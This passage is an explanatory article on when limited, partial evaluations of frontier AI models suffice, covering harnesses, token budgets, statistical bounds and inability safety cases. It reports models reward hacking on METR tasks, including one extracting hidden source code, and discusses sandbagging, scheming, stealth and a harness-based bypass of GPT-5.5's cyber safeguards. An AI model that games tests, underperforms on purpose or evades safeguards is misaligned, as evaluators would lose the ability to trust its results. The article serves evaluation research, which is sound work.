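# When a Partial Evaluation of an AI Model Is Enough and When It Must Be Repeated

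## What is a partial evaluation of an AI model?

A partial evaluation of an AI model is a test that has less access, time, effort or realism than the claim based on it requires, or that uses a different version of the model. Outside testers of new models can often run only partial evaluations. In February 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's new language model GPT-4.5. METR got access one week before the release, and to an earlier version than the one the public received. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers trying to determine whether a model is dangerous can often send it queries and read its answers but cannot look inside it.

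If the model fails most of its tasks during a week of testing, it may lack the ability being tested. It may also have refused to help, lost track of the task because the tester's software was crude, or hit a limit on how much text it could write. Or a later version may have gained the ability through further training. A week of queries may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters a good deal to anyone deciding on a release, though how much depends on what that person wants to conclude. A result that can't rule out misuse by a determined expert could still show that the model is weaker than one already on sale.

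### The working vocabulary

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a single test or measurement, from an assessment, which is the overall judgement that draws on it. For example, a set of virology troubleshooting questions, with professionals' scores for comparison, is an evaluation. The conclusion that a model would not help a novice make a pathogen is an assessment, and it may also rest on interviews, company documents and records of past incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the assessors non-public information of this kind for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

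Assessments usually test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. The report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

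A model seldom performs its best at the first request. Elicitation means trying to bring out its best performance, for instance by rewording the request, training the model further on similar tasks, or giving it a web browser. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out a task. On OpenAI's simulated computer networks, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that condensed the record of a long session and kept the relevant parts, so a harness without this feature would have made the model look weaker than it was. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write before the tester stops the run. OpenAI reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget on its own simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

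Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that restrict what a released model will do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its model Claude Opus 5 allow a search for security holes in source code but block the same search in compiled programs. A safeguards-off version of a model lacks the refusals or filters, and testers need one to learn what a user could do after getting around them. METR (2026) had access to one, called "railfree", for its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training, such as the early GPT-4.5 that METR tested.

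### Six ways to reduce a test

Charnock and colleagues treat depth of access, information about the model, and time as separate conditions of an evaluation. Effort, realism and which version was tested should be added, since each can be inadequate even when the other conditions are adequate.

| Reduction | What is missing | Usual error about the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Fine-tuning, the model's internals, sometimes a safeguards-off version | Understates: refusals and untried methods leave abilities hidden |
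| Information about the model | Details of training data, system prompt and the developer's own results | Either: a refusal can pass for inability, a memorised answer for skill |
| Time | Days to build new tests, repair failed runs and read the transcripts | Understates, but can overstate if nobody checks the successes |
| Effort (budget and harness) | Tokens, attempts and tools that a capable user would have | Understates |
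| Realism of the task | The activity of concern, with its real difficulties | Either, and often hard to tell which |
| Identity of the version | The model that users will receive | Understates if later training adds ability; otherwise uncertain |

Limited testing can understate a model's abilities, but it tends to overstate the strength of its safeguards, because a tester who makes only weak attacks finds few breaches. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, so evaluators worry more about them than about false alarms.

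Having more of one condition does not generally make up for lacking another. A tester with a complete description of the training data may still be unable to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, without access to the model's internals. A tester with only three days can make little use of a thick file of documents. Charnock and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word needs fewer samples for a precise estimate, so this access, one step beyond queries alone, can partly offset a short test period.

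During a long evaluation, the developer may also keep changing the model until the tested version differs too much from the released one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Recent tests have mostly had the opposite problem of too little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists three weeks for METR's work on GPT-5, eight days for AISI's on Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for AISI's on Claude Opus 4.6. An AI model compiled these figures from public documents and a person only spot-checked them, so they are more useful as rough estimates than as exact records. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, build a harness suited to the model or repeat failed tests.

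A tester's interpretation of a score depends on what they know about the model. A developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, may forbid a topic, and a tester who has not seen it can wrongly conclude that the model lacks knowledge of that topic. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization. Even a small disclosure can help. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, so METR learned something about what its evaluation might have missed without seeing those results.

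Testing a model with little effort nearly always understates its capabilities, but extra effort can also mislead. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns against improving a harness on the same tasks later used to score the model, because the score then overstates what the model can do on other tasks. Similarly, OpenAI says that a tester who attacks safeguards with a far larger budget than any plausible attacker would have may make a weakness look more likely or more severe than it is.

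It is hardest to know whether an evaluation overstates or understates the danger when its limitation is a lack of realism. Testers cannot ask a model to help with an actual biological attack, so they use a proxy task, which is an easier or safer substitute. In some trials, novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help. These trials overstate the danger insofar as the organisers provide the laboratory, materials and clear goal that a malicious group would have to obtain for itself. The same trials may also understate the danger, because they have too few participants to show a real effect or do not account for an attacker who combines two models with different strengths. The Frontier Model Forum lists problems of both kinds, and there is no general rule for working out their combined effect.

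A tester may unknowingly evaluate the wrong version of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that model providers sometimes swap in a weaker or compressed model under heavy load without telling anyone, and that updates during a test period can invalidate results already collected. A fix to a model's safeguards can cause the same problem. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it found a single attack method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says it fixed the flaw, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final configuration. AISI's evidence therefore concerned safeguards that OpenAI had since changed.

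Under this definition, a test is partial only in relation to a claim. METR runs many models through the same tasks with a small set of standard harnesses. This helps when comparing models, because a difference in scores then probably reflects the models. But the same test is partial as an estimate of the most that any one model could do, because that model might perform better with a harness built for it.

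### Who tests, when, and what depends on the result

Developers test their own models, mostly through teams separate from those that build them. Models are also tested by government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behaviour. Independence is a matter of degree. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

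Testing can begin while a model is still in training, with quick benchmarks that flag an unexpected jump in ability. Some risks arise before release, because a company's own staff and software use the model first. OpenAI evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, before using it internally, so that a bad result would block that use. Alignment is, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have had no access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it difficult to judge whether the protections inside the company are sufficient.

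Other tests come after release. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, and AISI tests released models partly to have a baseline for new ones. A test after release can still find a problem, but there are fewer ways to fix it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* makes this point about a new Claude model, noting that AISI had no part in testing it before launch, when Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

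Evaluations inform decisions such as whether to continue training, who may use the model, and which safeguards to include in a release. A law or code sometimes also requires the company to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes separating the people who run the tests from the named people who make the decisions and accept the remaining risk. Those decision-makers may see only a summary, so it needs to state the test conditions as well as the score. Before February 2025, AISI thought the science was not developed enough for an outside test to certify any system as safe.

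### Three responses to a weak test

One response is to rerun the test under fuller conditions. AISI has described a scheme that starts with a few days of automated tests. If the results suggest a relevant rise in ability, the institute spends one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert probing. A large jump or a worrying finding at that stage leads to several weeks of work with experts and perhaps trials with human participants. The scheme saves effort, but because a concerning or surprising result triggers the fuller test, a light test that misses an ability may also prevent the rerun that would have found it. AISI acknowledges this weakness as an open question.

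Evaluators can instead keep the result and narrow the claim. Where performance is still rising with the budget, OpenAI recommends reporting the score as performance under that harness and budget, and calling it a lower bound. A 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) narrowed a claim by adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far the narrowing can go. METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, here the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if they were left out. METR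 regarded none of these figures as robust, but it did conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but most of its support came from outside the test. Apollo went further with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, judging that the necessary experiments would take too long to develop, according to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes.

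When a developer must decide now and a narrower claim would not be enough, the remaining option is to act as if the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards without proof that they are necessary. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who choose safeguards sufficient for the whole range of abilities the model might turn out to have. The argument for doing so is that missing a dangerous ability may do far more harm than adding an unnecessary filter. But the filter still burdens legitimate users, such as security researchers. Someone must also test whether the safeguards work, and that test can be partial too. This approach suits some risks better than others. Filters on a public service limit misuse by outsiders, but they do little about a model that takes harmful actions inside the company before release. When the danger depends on wide public access, a developer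 can apply precautionary safeguards and limit the release while fuller tests continue.

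## What can a partial evaluation prove, and what can it not?

Even a three-day test on a small budget can prove that a model can find security holes in unfamiliar software, if the model finds one that works. If it finds nothing, the tester has learned only that it did not succeed with these prompts, tools and limits. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to check that a test has brought out a model's best performance. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a benchmark, and then 71% at the first attempt with a better harness.

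The limits on a partial evaluation, such as a short deadline or a crude harness, therefore weaken a failure as evidence more than a success. They can prevent a model from succeeding, but they don't invalidate a genuine success.

Even a genuine success must be described carefully. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. One success in fifty attempts doesn't show reliability, although for some dangers an occasional success is enough. The success is also specific to the kind of task tested. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but attackers don't draw their problems from it.

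Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument for the asymmetry that starts from the grader's limits, whereas most discussions start from the model's. If a grader cannot tell two inputs apart, it expects the same answer to both, and a model that can tell them apart can still give the same answer. If the grader can tell the inputs apart but the model cannot, the model has to give both the same answer, and a grader who tries both will notice. A model can therefore hide an ability to draw distinctions but cannot fake one, so anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is assuming that the model cooperated. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, since it assumes a model that knows how its grader perceives things and can compute whatever reply it needs. Real models may fall well short of that.

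A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, weigh a test result by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. By that standard, a failure is strong evidence of inability only if the test would probably have revealed the ability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a light test would reveal the ability 40% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 13%. If a thorough test would reveal it 90% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 2.4%. In practice, evaluators seldom know how often their test misses an ability, because measuring that requires a stronger test for comparison.

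### What different claims require

How good a test has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sorts most conclusions into three kinds, each with its own set-up and evidence.

| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the model can do tasks of this type | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, elicitation methods, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a credible proxy for the capability |
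| Controlled comparison: one model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards withstand the relevant attack | The strongest credible attack for the adversary in question | The behaviour at issue, the exact safeguards, the attack strategy and harness, and the attacker's budget |

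A partial evaluation can support a claim that a model can do a task, because one checked success shows that the model can do it at least once. A claim that the model can't do the task even under strong elicitation requires the full set-up in the table. A tester who lacked that set-up has to narrow the claim.

Partial testing works best for comparing models, since a small budget or a plain harness limits both. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers base safety arguments on such comparisons, which it calls relative capability assessments. A developer can argue that a new model poses acceptable risk because it consistently scores lower than a model that was safe enough to release without safeguards. The developer can also argue this if the new model performs about as well as one that specific safeguards have made safe, provided the developer gives it similar safeguards. Neither argument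 requires finding the limit of the new model's capabilities.

The weak point is the assumption that the test holds both models back equally. If one model depends on a feature the shared harness lacks, it will look weaker relative to the other than it is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model can gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, and still score lower on the usual benchmarks, so experts may need to examine the new ability separately. Old and new scores also stop being comparable when the measurement changes. After METR enlarged its task suite and switched testing software for its time-horizon estimates, it had to evaluate models again, even if the old results were sound.

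A single successful attack proves that safeguards have a weakness, but a failed attack proves only that they resist that attack. When AISI broke through GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a custom harness that maintained the bypass across conversation turns. A tester who could only type prompts might have found nothing, and could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompting. OpenAI wants the test to match the adversary, so a weak attack may be enough to support a claim about casual misuse.

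These categories leave out claims about what a model is inclined to do, such as whether it would deceive its users. OpenAI does not try to settle how outsiders should test these claims, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change which unintended behaviours appear.

### Successes that mislead

A success proves an ability only if the model actually did the task. OpenAI lists five hazards that evaluators should check for every time. Reward hacking and contamination make a model look stronger, refusals and sandbagging make it look weaker, and broken problems can do either.

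METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much excluding reward hacking can change a result. According to OpenAI's account, the model's success rate first implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them. How cheating was scored mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol.

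An inflated score in a test for dangerous abilities errs towards caution about the model tested, and can lead a company to restrict it unnecessarily. Developers also use old scores as reference points, so if reward hacking inflated an older model's score, an equally capable new model will look weaker and therefore safe to release.

Contamination includes both test questions that were in the training data and answers that the model can look up during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Broken problems can also distort results. Missing files, unreliable services and wrong reference answers can make a capable model fail, while other flaws let a weak model pass. For example, a programming task may come with the project's revision history, which may contain the finished repair.

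The format of the task also affects how much one success proves. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking skill, the model has to find a hidden piece of text that is usually random, so a lucky guess is almost impossible. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer proves almost nothing and the tester needs a score across many questions.

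Checking all this takes time, which a partial evaluation often lacks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process with about a thousand runs, and the runs alone could in theory finish in a day. Software and human reviewers flag suspicious runs, several people examine these, and METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. A tester with only three days may finish the runs but not the review, which leaves the successes as uncertain as the failures.

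### How much do repeated failures show?

Suppose a tester runs a task 20 times and the model fails every time. If the runs are independent and each has a true chance *p* of success, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − *p*)^20. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general formula for small medical trials. After *n* observations without an event, the one-sided upper bound is 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 20 runs the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, so 20 straight failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

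| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of such a result if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39.3% | 83% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 54% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 0.01% |

If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes, even though a user who also makes 20 attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying is especially useful when the user can tell at once whether an attempt worked, as in many cyber tasks.

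For this reason, OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost per successful solve as well as the success rate. At a 3% success rate, a success takes about 33 attempts on average. If each attempt cost $10 (an invented figure), a success would cost about $330, which almost any attacker could afford. If each attempt cost $100,000, most attackers could not afford that many attempts.

Ruling out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a success. With fewer runs, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would have more than a 5% chance of failing every one. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs. That many runs is practical for a short question, but for a task that takes a model hours, it may use up the evaluation's whole budget.

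Small samples can answer rough questions. The cancer drug cisplatin causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients, and Carter and Woolson consider treatments meant to prevent it. If seven patients take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, a researcher can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Seven patients are enough to decide that the treatment deserves a larger trial, but far too few to call it harmless. Similarly, 20 failed runs may be enough to claim that a model can't do a task reliably.

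Some harmful behaviours are too rare to show up in any realistic number of test runs. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study how likely each query is to produce such a behaviour, rather than just counting whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. They use this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they tested, for example whether a model would help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. A tester who can use this method learns more from a small sample, provided the pattern still holds at the larger scale.

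All these bounds cover only sampling error, the chance that the runs were unlucky. They assume that the test would reveal the ability if the model had it. If all 299 runs fail because the harness loses track of long tasks, the calculated bound of 1% doesn't apply to what the model could do with a better harness. The same is true if the model refused every time. Medical researchers face this problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly studies looked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part and for how long.

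The bounds also apply only to the task tested. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its time horizon of a little over 2 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who chose a task that GPT-5 always fails could run it hundreds of times and get a very low bound, even though the model reliably completes other tasks of the same length. METR makes only six runs per task but uses over a hundred tasks. For a claim about a whole field of activity, adding tasks is generally more useful than repeating the same one.

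### The inability argument

Failures matter most in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation have used them for years. Many safety cases for AI include an inability argument: the model cannot do X, even without safeguards, so it cannot cause harm Y. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version, which lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one.

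Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, do so for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Taken together, the published templates and the criticisms of them suggest an argument with seven premises:

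1. Harm Y requires ability X.
2. The developer has considered the relevant ways of causing Y.
3. The test tasks, and the pass mark on them, are a good guide to X.
4. The test covers the ways in which people would use the model.
5. The model scored below the pass mark, and the scores are sound.
6. The tester drew out as much of the model's ability as the threat requires.
7. The system in use can do no more than the system in the test.

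#### The link between the ability and the harm

No test of the model can establish that causing a harm requires certain capabilities, because this is a claim about the outside world. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, depended on the claim that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both a top human's skill at acting unnoticed and an awareness of its own situation. Its other claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

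Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues responded by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. Both accidents involved privileged access and a failure of ordinary controls, but no stealth. Although they don't show how likely a misaligned model would be to get such access, they show that the stealth requirement needs better support than it had. No amount of further testing for stealth would provide that support.

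A secure link, though, greatly reduces the testing required. If an attack has five necessary steps, it's enough to show that the model can't help with one step that the attackers can't manage alone. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment, and gives laboratory skill as a possible bottleneck for novices who want a biological weapon. A thorough test of that step may then be enough, while a shallow test of all five would not be.

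*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect arguments. A direct argument is that the model fails when it tries to manipulate people, and a realistic test of this needs human participants. An indirect argument is that the model lacks something manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or an understanding of other minds. This may be easier to test, but the argument then depends more on whether manipulation really requires the missing ability.

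#### Routes, tasks and set-ups

Goemans and colleagues describe each route to harm by its attacker, method and target. In their example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They propose that developers test the easiest routes first, because a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This saves a lot of work, but AI abilities are uneven compared with human ones, so the easiest route for a person may not be the easiest for a model. The argument also fails if a partial evaluation covered only the routes for which the testers already had tests.

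The template relies on monitoring after release to deal with new kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance. The developer promises to revise the safety case when it finds a new danger, and to take the model offline quickly if necessary. This is a sensible substitute where no test can be written, but it fails for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies.

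The tasks need a pass mark as well as realistic content. In the template, a non-expert with the model must not perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To set that mark, testers need to measure how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, or at least have experts estimate it. Without this baseline, it is unclear what a score of 30% means for safety. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest having outsiders check the selection. Balesni and colleagues add that the tasks must cover every relevant ability, unless poor results on the existing tests reliably predict poor results on the missing ones.

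An attacker might question the model in a chat window, or might build an agent around it that works through an attack with little supervision. The agent could do better than the chat attacker, so Goemans and colleagues want a separate evaluation for it. A tester who can only send single queries has no evidence about the agent, so even flawless chat results support a claim only about attackers who use chat.

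#### Elicitation

A partial evaluation most often fails to meet the premise about elicitation. Goemans and colleagues set the standard according to how sophisticated the attacker is. Limited elicitation may be enough when the threat comes from unsophisticated people, who would not get much more out of the model themselves. For sophisticated attackers, testers should improve their prompts and harness and fine-tune the model over several rounds, until they see no more avoidable failures and further effort brings little gain. Testers have not met this standard if the model's scores are still rising at the deadline.

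Even a tester who makes a full effort can miss some of what a model could do after release. For example, a government's hackers may be able to train it on a private collection of software flaws that the tester can't copy. The template therefore sets the maximum passing score low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not be dangerous. The same margin of safety could make some partial evaluations sufficient, if the tester has a rough idea of how much the test missed. The model might also have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, which extra effort by the tester may not reveal.

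Barnett and Thiergart argue that misuse is, in principle, a more manageable risk than a model acting on its own. For misuse, testers need only find what human attackers could find, and a developer can give them advantages such as a version of the model without safeguards and the ability to fine-tune it. This argument holds only while attackers lack the same advantages, so it depends on keeping the model's weights from being stolen. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester discovered. Outperforming human attackers is therefore not enough for that risk, and testers' failure to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

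#### From the tested model to the system in use

People usually connect a model to tools, give it a memory and let it build up information over weeks of work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to a safety case adapted from Google DeepMind's. One unresolved objection is that these additions might give a system a capacity for stealth that the tested model did not have. An evaluation of the model without them does not support the claim that the deployed system lacks this capacity, however well the testers did everything else.

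Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that these gaps affected Google DeepMind's evidence. They judged that the results moderately confirmed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on the model's awareness of its situation. These are qualitative judgements by a team of six looking for faults, and the team praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its own structure. Still, the drop from moderate to weak seems right, because the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks and the safety claim was about what the model could do anywhere inside the company.

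A developer can respond by relying less on the inability argument. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, many of its objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but they do less to weaken a case that relies mainly on controls and other safeguards. The paper even describes a strong case for removing the inability branch, which would shift much of the testing burden to the controls.

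### When a rerun pays

Even when a premise lacks support, running the test again may not be worthwhile. Under a simple rule from decision theory, a rerun is worthwhile when the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss avoided if it does, exceeds the expense of the rerun plus any loss from delaying the release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator from earlier still sees a 13% chance of a dangerous ability after the light test did not find one. If the model has the ability, releasing it with weak safeguards would cause a loss of $20 million, which stronger safeguards would prevent. A fuller evaluation costs $600,000 and would reveal nine in ten of the abilities that the light test missed. The chance that it changes the decision is 0.13 × 0.9, or about 12%. The fuller evaluation is worth its cost because it would avoid an expected loss of about $2.3 million.

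Repeating the light test costs only $200,000, but if the harness was the problem, the test will probably fail again for the same reason. If the rerun would reveal one in twenty of the missed abilities, its expected benefit is about $130,000, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth doing.

The fuller evaluation can also be a waste. Suppose the model is clearly weaker than one that has been on sale for a year without trouble, so the evaluator starts with a 0.5% chance of the dangerous ability instead of 20%. After the light test fails to find the ability, the chance is about 0.3%, and the fuller evaluation has an expected benefit of only about $54,000. If the developer has already decided to apply the stronger safeguards, the fuller evaluation has no value for that decision, although it might later justify removing them.

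The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would lower the value of a rerun, and anything the evaluators learn for the next model, which would raise it. The loss is the hardest number to estimate. If it is the harm from a mass-casualty attack, even a tiny chance of changing the decision justifies almost any test, and the remaining choice is which test is most likely to change it. The answer also depends on whose losses count, since a developer that considers only its own liability and reputation will find fewer reruns worthwhile than a government that considers the harm to everyone else.

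## How much capability do small budgets and weak test setups hide?

A fuller test is worth running only if the lighter one probably missed something. Evaluators have started to measure how much capability a test misses when they cap its token budget.

Tokens are fragments of text, a little shorter than the average word. A model working on a computer task runs a command, reads the result and decides what to run next. At each step it usually rereads the record of the session, and all of that text counts towards the token budget, so a long session can use millions of tokens. When the total reaches the budget, the tester records a failure, even if the model was one command away from succeeding.

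Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so they reach a token cap first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to complete it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. Tasks that take a person ten times as long required roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One-minute tasks took thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks took millions. Because the comparison uses only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, wasteful runs are probably not the whole explanation. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking.

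Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons a model may need more tokens. A large program takes more tokens to write than a small one, however good the programmer. A model may also do better on the same task if it can think for longer or try again. A tight token cap hides ability in both cases, but only the first reason explains why it hides the most on long tasks. Breaking into a company's network is a long task, so a small budget is especially likely to miss a model's ability to do it.

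### Raising the cap on hacking tasks

Until late 2025, a larger budget usually added cost but little capability, because models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports joint work with the AI security company Irregular. Each organization ran part of its private set of hacking tasks on models from November 2025 or earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates kept rising as the budget grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed a budget above 10 million tokens before any model solved them.

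Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take around 650 million tokens. Under this pattern, a tester can always get a little more out of the model, but each further gain takes more tokens than the last.

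At the 50-million cap, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at that average, which is little compared with the cost of a mistaken release. The study covered only hacking and had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness.

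The token cap also affects estimates of the time horizon, which here is the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over the years, although this understates what they can do. When AISI recalculated the horizon for 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models from the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every four months at the small budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

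The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. It comes from a statistical fit that extrapolates beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier said that without the 2.5-million cap, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

These results weaken the case for using small budgets to compare models. If the newer model can make better use of a long run, testing both models at the same small budget understates the difference in their capabilities. A developer who argues that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor should compare them at large budgets as well as small ones.

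### "The Last Ones"

AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" shows how a small budget can produce a false failure. The model starts with access to a small corporate network and must complete 32 steps to reach a final objective. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens.

If a tester ran this attack 299 times with a cap of 10 million tokens, every run would fail, on AISI's evidence, and the formula in the previous section would put the success rate below 1%. But with up to 100 million tokens, a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. Repeating the capped test would only make the tester more confident in a misleading result.

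Counting the steps a model completes is more informative than recording only whether it finished, because the count can rise long before the model reaches the end. Even finishing the attack does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network has no active defenders.

### Compaction and other features of the harness

A large budget only helps if the model can keep track of its work. A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and a long session outgrows this window well before it uses 30 million tokens. Compaction deals with this by replacing the older part of the session's record with a summary that the model writes.

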